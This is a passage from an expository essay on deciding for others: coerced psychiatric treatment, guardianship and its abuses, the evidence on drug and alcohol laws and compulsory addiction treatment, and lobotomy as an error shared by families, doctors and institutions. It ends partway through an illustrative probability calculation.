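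The evidence suggests that approval is at least not automatic. If drugs caused approval, patients medicated by force should approve more often, but *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* found that they approved less often (57.7% against 64.6%). Recovery seems to matter more. Psychiatric News' *Would a severely ill psychiatric patient thank you later for forcing medication* describes a London study of 94 patients who lacked capacity on admission. Only 35 fully regained it within a month, and about 83% of those 35 approved of their treatment, a higher share than among the rest. Stone would predict this result, though assessors may have been more likely to judge that patients had capacity if those patients accepted that they had been ill.

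The philosopher Eric Chwang defends later consent against the worry that hindsight distorts it. People can also misjudge their suffering in advance, yet nobody concludes that consent before an operation is worthless. On this view, distortion is a reason to ignore later approval only where it occurs. That is fair, but those cases are hard to identify. In 2022 Patricia agreed to a few days of tube feeding to avoid detention, and one of her doctors recalled her calling it a bit unpleasant but not a big deal. She now denies saying this.

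Approval also can't show that the intervention worked. In the Pittsburgh study of emergency detention, the patients who died after release could not say whether they approved, and some survivors may have been grateful for a stay that made them lose their jobs.

### Asking in advance to be overruled

A patient who has been through several crises can give consent before the next one. A person writes a self-binding directive while well, to ask clinicians to overrule their refusal during a later episode. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that the patient and a member of the treatment team usually both sign it, and that the patient can't revoke it in the circumstances it was written for. The Netherlands has an explicit law for such directives, but Germany doesn't.

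Self-binding directives suit bipolar disorder well because its severe episodes tend to recur, with recovery in between. Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed 932 people with the diagnosis, and 77% thought the directives were a good idea. Of the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82% were in favour, and most of these said that illness distorted their thinking. One respondent, who already gave staff permission for detention if necessary, wrote that this "gives back the power to me".

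Among the 65 who gave reasons against, about half had practical worries, such as that a plan might be out of date by the time it was used. Two-fifths thought their judgement when ill could still be valid. One person enjoyed mania, found it productive, and expected psychiatrists to press for a directive against it anyway. That person isn't obviously wrong, and a self-binding directive would settle the disagreement in favour of whoever was in control when it was signed.

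The survey probably overstates support for self-binding. The charity Bipolar UK sent it to about 20,000 people, and fewer than 6% completed it. The question began by saying that "some people" thought self-binding a good idea, then asked whether staff should respect a plan that the person no longer agreed with, without mentioning detention or forced medication. Still, 36% of the supporters who gave reasons had experienced detention, compared with 25% of the opponents, so support didn't come only from people who had never faced it.

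Somebody must also judge when the crisis covered by a directive has begun. If clinicians act too early, they overrule a person who is still capable of changing their mind. If they wait until the illness is beyond doubt, the directive achieves little that ordinary detention law wouldn't.

### Guardians

When someone loses capacity for years and has left no instructions, a court can appoint a guardian to decide for them. The oldest known Roman form of guardianship needed no court. The Twelve Tables, a law code from about 450 BC, put a madman and his property under the power of his nearest relatives through the male line, who were also likely to inherit from him. Later Roman law suspended the guardian's powers whenever the person was lucid. An English statute of the early fourteenth century similarly required the king to look after a lunatic's lands and return them if the owner recovered.

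In a typical American state today, the process goes as follows.

1. A relative, a hospital or a social worker files a petition explaining why the person needs a guardian.
2. The court notifies the person and their family, and may appoint a lawyer or an investigator.
3. A doctor or another professional reports on what the person can and can't do.
4. A judge holds a hearing, usually requires clear and convincing evidence, and decides which powers to transfer. They may cover money, medical care, where the person lives, or all of these.
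5. The guardian lists the person's property, acts for their benefit, and reports to the court, usually once a year.
6. The person or someone else can ask the court to restore their rights.

England calls such guardians deputies. The Court of Protection is supposed to make a single decision itself where that is enough, and otherwise to keep a deputy's powers as narrow and brief as practicable. Deputies report to the Office of the Public Guardian, which supervises roughly 60,000 of them. East Sussex County Council's *A guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that a deputy can be a relative, a friend or a professional. If someone who lacks capacity has no family, friends or legal representative, an independent advocate must take part in decisions about serious medical treatment or a long stay in hospital or a care home. The advocate partly replaces the relatives who would otherwise object.

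Nobody knows how many Americans have guardians, because many courts don't count them. The usual estimate, from the National Center for State Courts, is about 1.3 million adults with combined assets of at least $50 billion. Researchers know even less about whether guardianship makes people healthier or safer, since people who have guardians were generally worse off before they got one.

Courts have sometimes failed to check guardians at all. In 2010 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, examined 20 cases in which guardians had stolen or improperly obtained $5.4 million from 158 people. Its investigators also applied for guardian certification in four states using two invented identities, one with bad credit and one with a dead person's Social Security number, and met the requirements in all four.

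In 2013, a professional guardian in Nevada named April Parks came to the home of Rudy and Rennie North, a retired couple, with a court order they knew nothing about. She moved them into a care facility that day, and their daughter found out afterwards. Parks charged her fees to the estates of the people she controlled, so she profited from each new appointment. For years the court barely examined her bills. In 2019 a judge sentenced her to at least 16 years in prison for exploiting her wards. The law had provided for a hearing, evidence and reports, but nobody with an interest in the Norths' freedom attended the hearing.

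Ending a guardianship can be difficult even without theft. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years under a conservatorship while she recorded albums and performed in Las Vegas. Her father controlled it for most of that time. In 2021 she told the court she hadn't known she could ask to end it. Unlike emergency detention in Pennsylvania, guardianship normally has no deadline and continues until somebody persuades a judge to end it. The person under guardianship has the strongest reason to try, but has often lost control of the money needed to hire a lawyer.

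### Choosing one's own helper

A person who still has capacity can sign a power of attorney, naming someone to decide for them later, and so avoid a court-appointed guardian. The retired man with the sleeping tablets could have named his wife, who would have known his habits and charged nothing. But attorneys in England don't have to file annual reports as deputies do, so a bad choice may go unnoticed until a relative or a bank complains.

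Supported decision-making leaves the decision with the person. Supporters explain the options, help the person think about them and tell others what the person has decided, as C's father and friend did in September. In Virginia in 2013, Jenny Hatch, a woman with Down's syndrome, fought her mother's attempt to put her under a guardian who could decide where she lived. The judge let her live with the friends she had chosen, made them her guardians for one year, and told them to prepare her to make her own decisions with support.

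| Arrangement | Who chooses the helper | If the person objects at the time | Routine outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardianship | A court | The guardian can usually go ahead | Reports to a court or public office |
| Power of attorney | The person, in advance | The attorney can overrule them if they have lost capacity | Usually none |
| Supported decision-making | The person, at the time | The person's decision stands | Usually none |
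| Self-binding directive | The person and a clinician, in advance | Clinicians can treat them anyway | Someone must confirm that the crisis has begun |

Support works best when a person struggles to understand or communicate, and is less useful when someone understands well but rejects the helpers' advice because of an illness. Patricia had specially assigned carers and a treatment plan she had helped write, but the plan lasted eight days. Supporters can also manipulate the person they are helping, and this may be harder to detect than a guardian's misconduct because the law treats the decision as the person's own.

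### The case against deciding for others

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities wants governments to abolish guardianship and involuntary psychiatric treatment. In a 2014 interpretation of the UN disability convention, it objected to capacity tests because officials apply them mainly to disabled people, while a healthy mountaineer can make a fatal decision without having to pass one. It also objected that assessors claim to judge how another person's mind works, then deny equal legal standing to those who fail. When support isn't enough to establish what someone wants, the committee says others should follow the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences instead of their best interests.

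C's case gives some support to the second objection, because two psychiatrists who interviewed her thought she lacked capacity and a third thought she had it. The first objection is stronger against mental health law than against the test itself, which can apply to anyone with a disturbance of the mind or brain, including a concussed mountaineer.

Gergel and colleagues reply that many people with bipolar disorder recognize their own loss of capacity and want others to act on it. A ban on involuntary treatment would deny them help they have chosen, even though the committee supports planning in advance. Their survey can't show that people who never asked for this help should receive it too. More generally, a person's will and preferences can conflict. Patricia wants to live but doesn't want the tube, and whoever chooses the best interpretation of her wishes is still deciding for her. Another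 UN body, the Human Rights Committee, accepts involuntary detention as a last resort.

Several countries have moved partway toward the committee's position. Peru in 2018 and Colombia in 2019 largely replaced guardianship for disabled adults with support in making their own decisions. Spain followed in 2021 but kept court-appointed representatives for exceptional cases. Ireland began to abolish adult wardship in 2023 and gave its courts three years to review every existing ward's case. Texas recognized supported decision-making agreements in 2015, and many other American states have since done the same. No country has fully accepted the committee's position on psychiatric treatment.

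In England, the wording of the four-part test hadn't changed as of August 2026, but passing it may not let detained patients refuse treatment. The Mental Health Act 1983 lets the clinician in charge treat a detained patient's mental disorder without consent, even if the patient has capacity. A specialist unit admitted Patricia under that Act in September 2025. On 30 June 2026 she asked the Court of Protection to stop the force-feeding. The next day the unit stopped letting her eat and drink, although she was still willing to, and began to feed her entirely by tube, using restraint and sedation. Peel (2026), in *Re Patricia (MHA 1983 and s28 MCA 2005)*, ruled that the court had no power to intervene, because Parliament had left such treatment to clinicians.

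So C could refuse treatment that would have saved her life, while a detained patient with equally good judgement can't refuse treatment for a mental disorder. Reformers have proposed a single law for mental and physical illness that would allow compulsory treatment only when a person lacks capacity. Northern Ireland passed one in 2016 but has brought only parts of it into force. England's Mental Health Act 2025 keeps the two systems separate, but it narrows the grounds for detention and encourages patients to record their wishes in advance. The government expects to take about ten years to introduce it fully. In the meantime, Patricia can challenge her treatment through judicial review or a human rights claim.

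## Do drug laws reduce the harm people do to themselves?

A judge can spend days on one patient's reasons for refusing food or dialysis, but laws about alcohol, medicines and illegal drugs apply to millions of people, and the officials who write them never meet the drinkers and toddlers they hope to protect. These laws can reduce the harm people do to themselves in at least six ways, some of which work only if somebody notices a particular person.

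| Measure | How it could reduce harm | Who has to notice the individual |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the price | People buy less | Nobody |
| Making dangerous products harder to reach or open | It delays a child or a person in crisis | Nobody |
| Restricting who may buy | Young people find the product harder to get | A shopkeeper, who checks only their age |
| Requiring a prescription | A professional considers whether the drug suits the patient | A doctor |
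| Punishing possession | People fear arrest | A police officer |
| Ordering abstinence or treatment | Testing or confinement interrupts the habit | A court or a doctor, then whoever does the testing |

The foreman with vodka in his flask can hide his drinking from the company doctor, but he has to pay more for vodka if the government raises its price. His workmates who drink two pints on a Friday may also have to pay more, although they don't need protection.

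*Area-Level Social Determinants of Alcohol-Related Mortality*, a research review, links the American drinking age of 21 to fewer alcohol-related road deaths. A shopkeeper needs to know only a customer's age to enforce that limit, but a doctor has to judge each patient before prescribing a drug. That judgement failed on a large scale in the American opioid epidemic.

### Child-resistant caps

The World Health Organization considered child-resistant packaging effective but found insufficient evidence that teaching small children about poison works, according to *Prevention of unintentional injuries in children under five years*. A US law of 1970, quoted in *Chasing red herrings*, defines this packaging as significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time but not difficult for normal adults. It doesn't have to stop every child. *Paediatric poisoning fatalities*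 describes child-resistant caps mainly as a way to delay children until an adult can step in, so someone still needs to be watching.

The American rules on child-resistant caps were extended to oral prescription drugs in 1974. In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, Rodgers (1996) compared the death rate among children under five from 1974 to 1992 with the rate expected without the caps, given long-term safety trends and changes in how many of these drugs people took. The caps appeared to prevent 1.4 deaths a year per million children (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.95), a reduction of about 45%. That comes to about 460 deaths prevented over the 19 years.

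The economist W. Kip Viscusi doubted that the caps helped. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), he pointed out that parents might leave a cap off because it was hard to open. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (1985) found no downward shift in poisoning rates for products with safety caps, and more poisonings from related products without caps. Viscusi thought the caps had made parents less careful, though he couldn't fully separate this from other changes in behaviour.

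Both findings could be partly right, because Viscusi looked at poisonings and Rodgers at deaths. A child slowed down by a cap may still swallow something, but less of it. Rodgers's result deserves more weight because it covers a longer period and deaths are harder to miscount, but it depends on a guess about how quickly deaths would have fallen anyway.

In the US, poisoning killed 216 children under five in 1972 and 17 in 2018, according to Bragg's *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries* (2025). Deaths then rose to 97 in 2022 and 90 in 2023. Of the 90, 66 were in a category that includes heroin and fentanyl, which dealers sell without child-resistant caps. All other substances killed 24 children, fewer than the total for all poisonings in almost every year of the 2010s. The caps probably still work on the products that have them.

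Manufacturers can also change a product faster than legislators change the rules. A 2015 US law requires child-resistant packaging for liquid nicotine, and reports of children getting hold of e-cigarettes fell at first. Rosen, Bartsche and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Nicotine Exposures Reported to US Poison Centers*, found that these reports then rose from 2,044 in 2016 to 7,009 in 2023, as the market moved to disposable and cartridge devices. A toddler can activate some of these just by sucking on them. Reports of children inhaling nicotine from any product rose from 70 to 5,292. Few of the children were seriously harmed, but the packaging law did little to stop them inhaling nicotine from the new devices.

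Canada had similar trouble with cannabis, even though it required child-resistant packaging and limited the dose in each package. Cannabis accounted for 3.1% of hospital admissions for poisoning among children under ten in 2015 and 29.0% in 2021, according to *Pediatric Hospitalizations for Unintentional Cannabis Poisonings and All-Cause Poisonings*. After cannabis sweets and other edibles became legal, the rate more than doubled in three provinces that allowed their sale but didn't increase further in one that banned them. This is weak evidence because only one province banned sales, but it suggests that keeping a product out of the house protects children better than child-resistant packaging does.

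Making dangerous things harder to reach can also protect adults. A suicidal crisis is often brief, and many people who can't act on it immediately don't look for another way. In 2016, a large international review led by the psychiatrist Gil Zalsman concluded that the evidence for restricting access had strengthened over the previous decade. Restricting access can work even when nobody knows who is in crisis, which the studies of psychiatric detention suggest is often hard for doctors to tell.

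### Scotland's minimum price for alcohol

On 1 May 2018 Scotland banned the sale of alcohol for less than 50p a unit. A British unit is 10 millilitres of pure alcohol, so a standard bottle of vodka could no longer cost less than about £13. Most drinks in pubs already cost far more than this, so the law mainly affected cheap, strong alcohol from shops, which the heaviest drinkers buy most.

Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, estimated how many deaths Scotland would have had without the law. They modelled monthly deaths from 2012, using England, which had no minimum price, as a control. In the 32 months after the law began, deaths caused entirely by alcohol were 13.4% lower than expected, or about 156 fewer a year (95% confidence interval 69 to 243). When the researchers reran the analysis as if the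 law had started six months earlier, most of the effect disappeared, as it should if the law was responsible. Leaving out the pandemic hardly changed the result.

Alcohol sales fell by only about 3%, but this could have reduced deaths by 13% because the households that bought the most alcohol cut back the most, and the risk of death rises steeply with heavy drinking. The reduction in deaths was concentrated in the poorest 40% of areas.

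The law may also have harmed some people. Hospital admissions for the short-term effects of drinking, such as alcohol poisoning, were 9.9% higher than expected, though chance could explain the difference. Wyper and colleagues suggest that some drinkers may have got drunk faster because they spent less on food or switched from cider to spirits.

It is less clear whether people already dependent on alcohol drink less when it costs more. Buykx, Perkins and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of Scotland's minimum unit pricing for alcohol policy*, interviewed 706 people receiving treatment for alcohol problems in Scotland and northern England. The share of Scottish patients who paid an average of less than 50p a unit fell from 60.6% to 6.3% within months of the law taking effect. Their drinking fell from about 188 units a week before the law to 168 soon afterwards, then rose to 192. Neither change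 differed significantly from the change in England.

The interviews can't rule out a moderate effect, because the researchers planned a sample that could detect a 20% fall in drinking but recruited fewer people than they wanted. They also interviewed different patients each time. If the price led some people to cut down enough to stay out of treatment, they wouldn't have been in the later samples.

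Christopher Snowdon argues in *The Spectator* that minimum pricing for alcohol failed and that the only study in its favour compares Scotland with an imaginary version of itself. During the pandemic, alcohol deaths rose by four per 100,000 people in Scotland and by three in England. But Scotland started with roughly twice England's death rate, so its increase was proportionally smaller. Snowdon is right that the study's estimate depends on a model, but so does any estimate of the deaths a law prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the law.

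Recent figures are consistent with the favourable view but can't confirm it. England had 7,776 alcohol-specific deaths in 2025, 29% more than in 2019 (Institute of Alcohol Studies, *Alcohol-specific deaths rise in England in 2025*, 2026). Scotland had 1,152, down 3% in a year (National Records of Scotland, *Alcohol-specific deaths fall 3%*, 2026). That is about 13% more than in 2019, when Scotland's total of 1,020 was unusually low.

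A fixed minimum price also has less effect as other prices rise. Scotland raised its minimum from 50p to 65p in September 2024, when about 63p would have kept up with inflation. *Public health impacts of increasing the minimum unit price for alcohol* (Holmes, Morris and colleagues, 2026) estimates with a computer model that this increase would cut drinking by 12% and prevent 2,578 deaths wholly due to alcohol over 20 years. But the model makes the change in 2019 and then raises the price with inflation, so it describes a much larger increase than Scotland made. By 2024, the old minimum was worth about 40p at the prices when it was introduced, and the increase brought it back to a little over 50p. The model's results imply that such a change would reduce drinking by around 4%. The Sheffield Addictions Research Group's *Natural experimental evaluation of increasing the minimum unit price for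 alcohol*, which studies the actual increase, should give a better estimate of its effect.

### Portugal's panels and Oregon's tickets

Unlike higher prices, a penalty for possession can give someone a criminal record. It might deter some people from trying a drug, but it can also cause users to lose their jobs and make them afraid to ask for help. Portugal and Oregon both stopped treating possession of small amounts as a crime, but they replaced the criminal penalties with very different policies.

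Since July 2001, police in Portugal have sent anyone they catch with up to about ten days' supply of a drug to a local panel, whose members usually have backgrounds in law, health or social work. The panel asks about the person's drug use and tries to judge whether they are dependent. If they aren't, it usually suspends the case. It encourages dependent users to enter treatment and can impose fines or other penalties, but it can't force anyone into treatment. Dealing is still a crime.

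The criminologists Caitlin Hughes and Alex Stevens reported in 2010 that new HIV cases among Portuguese drug users had fallen from 907 in 2000 to 267 in 2008. But Portugal also expanded treatment, from about 24,000 people in 1998 to 39,000 in 2008, so the change in the law can't explain the whole decline. Overdose deaths also fell after the reform, then began to rise again in the 2010s after the government cut and reorganized drug services, even though the law on possession had not changed. Portugal is good evidence that a country can stop prosecuting drug users without disaster, but weaker evidence that this saves lives by itself.

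Oregon voters passed Measure 110 in November 2020, and it took effect the following February. Police could give someone with a small amount of drugs a $100 ticket, which the person could cancel by calling a hotline for a health screening. Most people ignored the tickets, and the hotline received only 119 calls in its first 15 months. The treatment money the measure had promised was slow to arrive.

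Drug users in Portugal have to meet with people who ask about their drug use, while those in Oregon had to seek out that conversation themselves. When Oregon removed the punishment, it also removed one of the few occasions when somebody would have noticed and judged the problem. That plausibly explains why the measure had a disappointing effect on treatment, but it doesn't show that the measure killed people.

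Overdose deaths rose sharply in Oregon after Measure 110 decriminalized possession of small amounts of drugs in February 2021. In a 2023 study, the economist Noah Spencer compared Oregon with an average of other states, weighted to match its overdose deaths before the measure. He attributed 182 extra deaths to the measure in its first year, an increase of 23%. Spruha Joshi and colleagues, also in 2023, used a similar method and found no link between the measure and overdose deaths.

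Fentanyl, a synthetic opioid much stronger than heroin, may explain the rise. It had taken over the drug supply in the eastern US years earlier and spread quickly through Oregon's in the first half of 2021, just as Measure 110 began. Comparing Oregon with states where fentanyl had arrived earlier could therefore make deaths caused by the drug look like an effect of the law. In 2024 Michael Zoorob and colleagues accounted for fentanyl's spread using the share of seized drugs that contained it. Measure 110 appeared to increase deaths only when they left out this adjustment.

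The adjustment could hide some harm if decriminalization helped fentanyl spread. This seems unlikely to explain much, because fentanyl was spreading along the whole West Coast. Washington is also an imperfect comparison, because its supreme court struck down the state's possession law in the same month Measure 110 took effect. On balance, the evidence doesn't support blaming the measure for most of the deaths, although a smaller effect in either direction is possible.

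Oregon made drug possession a crime again in September 2024, and many counties now offer treatment or other help instead of prosecution. Overdose deaths have since fallen in Oregon, but they have also fallen in most of the country.

### Two breath tests a day

In 2005 South Dakota began an unusually close monitoring program called 24/7 Sobriety. Courts order people arrested for or convicted of alcohol-related offences, mostly drink-driving, to stop drinking. Participants take a breath test every morning and evening or wear a bracelet that detects alcohol. Anyone who fails a test goes to jail immediately, typically for a night or two.

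These people already know that they can ruin their health and lose their licence by drinking. But those consequences are uncertain and may be years away, whereas if they drink tonight, they go to jail tomorrow morning. Participants passed more than 99% of their scheduled breath tests in the programme's early years. Evidently many people with drinking problems can stay sober for months without learning anything new about alcohol, if somebody checks them twice a day.

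South Dakota's counties adopted the programme at different times, so researchers could compare changes in counties that had it with changes in counties that didn't yet. The first such study, which Beau Kilmer and colleagues published in 2013, found that repeat drink-driving arrests fell by 12% and domestic violence arrests by 9%. Its evidence on road crashes was mixed. The second study found that deaths from all causes fell by 4.2%, according to *Criminal justice alcohol program linked to decreased mortality* (2016), an announcement from NIH, the US health agency that funded the study.

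The 4.2% fall in deaths surprised the researchers, and it does seem too large. About 17,000 people, nearly 3% of the state's adults, took part between 2005 and mid-2011. If they would otherwise have died at the same rate as other adults, preventing all their deaths would have reduced the total by only about 3%. Heavy drinkers face a higher risk of dying, but drink-drivers also tend to be younger than most people who die. The researchers suggest that participants' spouses and friends may have drunk less too. This is plausible, since couples influence each other's drinking, but a good part of the fall may be due to chance or some other change in those counties.

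Later studies followed individuals. Kilmer and Midgette (2020), in *Criminal Deterrence*, looked at people arrested for drink-driving for the second or third time. They compared people arrested in counties that did and didn't offer the programme, much as the Pittsburgh researchers compared people seen by strict and lenient doctors, because offenders don't usually choose where to be arrested based on a county's alcohol policy. After a year, participants were 13.7 percentage points less likely to have been arrested again or had their probation revoked, a reduction of about half compared with similar people outside the programme. There were still signs of a benefit after two and three years, but those estimates were less certain.

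Nicosia, Kilmer and colleagues (2023) found in *Association of an Alcohol Abstinence Program With Mortality* that participants arrested for drink-driving had roughly half the risk of death of non-participants. This fits the county result only if participants were at much higher risk than other adults or many people around them also benefited. Participants may also have been more likely to survive even without the programme, which is harder to rule out here than for the county result.

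No randomized trial has settled the question. Judges would have to let chance decide which repeat drink-drivers went unmonitored, and the trial would need a very large number of drivers to detect a difference in deaths. If it assigned individuals, it could also miss the benefits to their families. The closest randomized evidence is from HOPE, a Hawaiian scheme that used frequent drug tests and short jail terms for people on probation. An early trial in Hawaii found much less drug use and fewer arrests, but a later one with about 1,500 people in four other states found no overall reduction in arrests. Alcohol may suit this approach better because two breath tests a day catch most drinking.

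The rules also matter when another government copies the programme. *Transferring 24/7 sobriety from South Dakota to South London* describes how a deputy mayor heard about it at a private policing forum and brought it to London. English law excluded alcohol-dependent people from the sobriety order, so the London version left out many of those with the least control over their drinking.

### Treatment by force

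Compulsory addiction treatment usually means a locked ward. This restricts people much more than 24/7 Sobriety, which lets them go home every night, so it needs better evidence. In 2023 Anees Bahji and colleagues reviewed 42 studies with 354,420 participants. Only seven comparisons with voluntary treatment favoured compulsion, mostly because people stayed in treatment longer, and only one of the seven found that they used fewer drugs.

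Collins (2025), in *Narrative Review of the Literature on Involuntary Treatment for Substance Use Disorder*, argues that even this overstates how well the subject has been studied. By Collins's count, only eight of the 42 studies covered people the state had locked up for treatment, and none of those eight found a clear improvement in drug use. Most of the others covered people a court had told to accept treatment or face a penalty. The two groups may well respond differently, because someone who chooses treatment over jail has at least made a choice.

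Reviewers have not found much evidence for court-ordered treatment either. *Effectiveness of legally mandated non-custodial drug and alcohol treatment orders* (Campbell, Cowie and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies with 4,643 people, including seven randomized trials, and found no differences in depression, positive drug tests or serious harm. But the comparison of drug tests included only ten people, and no study reported how well participants were functioning, so these results can't show that court-ordered treatment fails.

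*Involuntary treatment for alcohol and other drugs* (O'Reilly and Wilkinson, 2024), an Australian review, is somewhat more favourable to locked treatment. Some studies in it found that people used fewer drugs and less medical care afterwards, and voluntary patients did as well as involuntary ones or slightly better. One study matched 60 American veterans whom the authorities had committed for alcohol treatment with 60 who had volunteered. The committed veterans stayed sober for an average of 117 days and the volunteers for 100, a difference that chance could explain.

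These comparisons don't show whether a family should force a man who refuses to see a doctor into treatment, because the alternative for him is no treatment. Bahji and colleagues found no study that compared compulsory treatment with no treatment. Patients who don't want help are also likely to have a worse outlook than volunteers. If the two groups do equally well, compulsion may have helped the unwilling patients, or both groups may have improved without much help from the treatment. Only a comparison with similar people who were left untreated could show which explanation is right.

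Researchers now generally consider it unethical to assign people to compulsory treatment at random, but there is one trial from the 1980s. Diana Chapman Walsh and colleagues randomly assigned 227 factory workers with alcohol problems to compulsory hospital treatment, compulsory Alcoholics Anonymous meetings or a choice of treatment. Workers who refused could lose their jobs. Over the next two years, 23% of the hospital group needed further inpatient treatment, compared with 38% of those given a choice and 63% of those sent only to meetings. In this trial, the type of treatment the employer required mattered at least as much as whether workers had a choice. These workers had jobs to protect, unlike many people on locked addiction wards.

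### Overdose after release

People who take opioids regularly develop tolerance, which means they need more of the drug to produce the same effect, including the effect on breathing. Tolerance fades during weeks on a locked ward. A patient who then returns to their old dose may stop breathing, because the treatment has lowered the limit they knew when they went in.

The risk is especially high just after release. Collins cites a Swedish study in which patients' risk of death was 2.6 to 3.7 times higher in the first two weeks after compulsory care than later. The study compares the same group at different times, so the severity of their addiction can't easily explain the whole difference. However, the later rate would fall somewhat as the most vulnerable died. In a small American study, a third of patients relapsed on the day they left.

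Other evidence is harder to interpret. In Massachusetts, people with a history of compulsory treatment were more likely to die of an overdose than people without one, but courts presumably commit those at greatest risk. A study found that opioid deaths rose more in 2020 and 2021 in states that allow compulsory treatment than in states that don't, but fentanyl reached different states at different times, which also weakens the studies of Oregon.

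Voluntary detoxification also lowers tolerance, so the danger isn't limited to compulsory treatment. Methadone and buprenorphine, two long-acting opioids that doctors prescribe for addiction, reduce the risk by relieving craving and keeping tolerance from disappearing. Collins notes that American institutions for compulsory treatment rarely provide this standard of care. Detaining people because they can't control their opioid use, then releasing them without medication, interrupts their drug use but does little to help them regain that control.

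Governments are expanding compulsory treatment anyway. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages states to commit more homeless people to institutions and describes most of them as addicted to drugs, mentally ill or both. The order can't commit anyone by itself because state law determines who qualifies. Collins counts 34 states that allow commitment for addiction alone, although many of them don't use these laws, partly because they lack suitable places to send people.

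In early 2025, most Canadian mental health laws didn't specify whether addiction counted as a mental disorder, according to the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction's *Involuntary Treatment for Severe Substance Use Disorders* (2025). Doctors typically detained people with addictions only if they also had another disorder. In May 2025, Alberta passed the Compassionate Intervention Act, which lets relatives, health professionals and police officers apply to have someone treated for addiction. A panel can order up to three months in a secure facility or six months of treatment in the community.

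Alberta and six other provinces already let parents seek compulsory care for a child under 18. In an Alberta study that the Canadian centre describes, some parents who had done so were grateful that it kept their child safe for a time. Many were disappointed that it did little to change their child's drug use and that so little support followed, and some said their child no longer trusted them.

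## What happens when the correctors are wrong?

When a parent in Alberta asks for compulsory treatment for a child, the parent, the doctors and the law are layers of correction that can each protect the child. Several layers should be safer than one, because a doctor can turn down a parent's bad idea, but only if the layers make different mistakes. When several layers make the same mistake, which is called a shared error here, none of them catches it. Foot-binding was a shared error, and modern medicine has made others.

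### Lobotomy

In November 1935 Egas Moniz, a neurologist in Lisbon, began treating mental illness by having a surgeon destroy some of the nerve fibres connecting the frontal lobes to the rest of the brain. He called the operation leucotomy; Americans later called it lobotomy. He reported that seven of his first 20 patients recovered, seven improved and six stayed the same. He wrote this up less than four months after the first operation and never seriously considered that anyone might be worse, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2026), an essay on the psychologist Elliot Valenstein's history of lobotomy. José de Matos Sobral Cid, the psychiatrist who had supplied the first patients and got them back afterwards, told a meeting in Paris in 1936 that the operation had diminished them. In 1937 Moniz nevertheless described it as "always safe", according to *The Evolution of Modern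 Ablative Surgery*.

The neurologist Walter Freeman and the surgeon James Watts performed the first American lobotomy in September 1936, on a woman with depression. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) reports that six days later she was disoriented and agitated and had trouble with language, but was still counted as a success. Freeman and Watts later came to see disorientation, a symptom of brain damage, as a sign that the operation was working, so they could mistake some of their worst results for their best. Where possible, they kept patients awake under local anaesthetic and asked them to sing or to subtract sevens from 100. If a patient stayed alert, they often destroyed more of the brain.

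El-Hai's *Godfather of the Lobotomy* estimates that surgeons performed 40,000 to 50,000 lobotomies in the United States and up to 100,000 worldwide. The American figure may be too high. The historian Edward Shorter counts about 18,600 patients by 1951, so more than half of the operations would have to have come after that year, even though the annual number peaked at 5,074 in 1949. In England and Wales, surgeons operated on more than 10,000 people between 1942 and 1954. The US government lobotomized roughly 2,000 mentally ill veterans in its own hospitals, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation quoted in Roll Call's *The Lobotomy Files* (2013). Some of the veterans felt better, but the surgery often left them unable to look after themselves.

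Hospitals usually asked relatives to consent to a lobotomy, and some relatives requested one. Baur (2013), in *Family influence and psychiatric care*, found such requests in the letters of a Devon mental hospital, particularly after the radio reported that Moniz had won a Nobel Prize for the operation. The hospital's superintendent had seen no striking success in his first five cases and sometimes refused. Some families then moved the patient to a hospital that would operate. The families visited, wrote letters and hoped the patient would come home, so they don't seem to have been trying to get rid of anyone.

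The Nobel committee had honoured Moniz in 1949 for discovering the operation's "therapeutic value" in certain psychoses, as Nobel Prize Outreach's *Egas Moniz* records. A cautious daughter in Devon who consulted a doctor, a newspaper and the Nobel citation might therefore have found all three reassuring. But much of their information came from the people who performed the operations.

Doctors already knew a good deal about the damage. The British psychiatrist Maurice Partridge followed 300 patients and found some impairment of personality in practically every case, according to *Results of Leucotomy*, a review of his work. The reviewer still thought the benefits outweighed the harm, because nearly all the patients had been severely ill for a long time and 54 of the 85 with mood disorders had recovered. *A Progress Study of Lobotomized and Control Patients* reported a death rate from surgery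 of 2% to 3% and seizures in 10% to 15% of patients, but said that doctors generally didn't consider the seizures burdensome.

To judge whether the benefits outweighed this damage, doctors needed to know how similar patients did without surgery. About 37% of the lobotomy patients in *A Progress Study* left hospital, although doctors had often considered them hopeless. *Mental health outcomes before psychotropic medications* cites a study in which 72.5% of people first admitted with schizophrenia between 1943 and 1952 left hospital within ten years. These figures aren't directly comparable, because lobotomy patients had often been ill for longer and new drugs helped some of the others, but they show that a discharge after surgery is weak evidence that the surgery worked.

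In 1958, 23 years after Moniz's first operation, A. A. Robin published a comparison of 198 leucotomy patients with 198 similar patients who had received other treatment. The operation didn't improve patients' behaviour or their chances of leaving hospital and staying out. In *Open Minds*, a doctor's column in *The Spectator*, Howard (1959) praised the study but thought it might have missed benefits for outpatients. He concluded that leucotomy had a small but secure place "until something better comes along".

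A better treatment had arrived a few years earlier, in 1954, when American regulators approved chlorpromazine, the first antipsychotic drug. Astral Codex Ten argues that lobotomy ended because the drug was cheaper and simpler, without any great reckoning among doctors. *Psychiatric neurosurgery and the Theory of Mind network* suggests that concern for human rights may have mattered most, but it places the decline between about 1960 and 1980, after most of the operations. If Shorter is right that American operations peaked in 1949, the drug can't be the whole explanation either. The account in *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* seems about right. It also points to professional criticism, bad publicity and operations without consent, but concludes that drugs were decisive.

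### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose that a relative, a hospital doctor and a medical board each have to approve a treatment, and that each fails to stop 30% of the harmful ones. These numbers are invented. If the three make their mistakes independently, so that a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the share of harmful treatments that gets past all of them is

$$0.3\times0.3\times0.3=0.027$$

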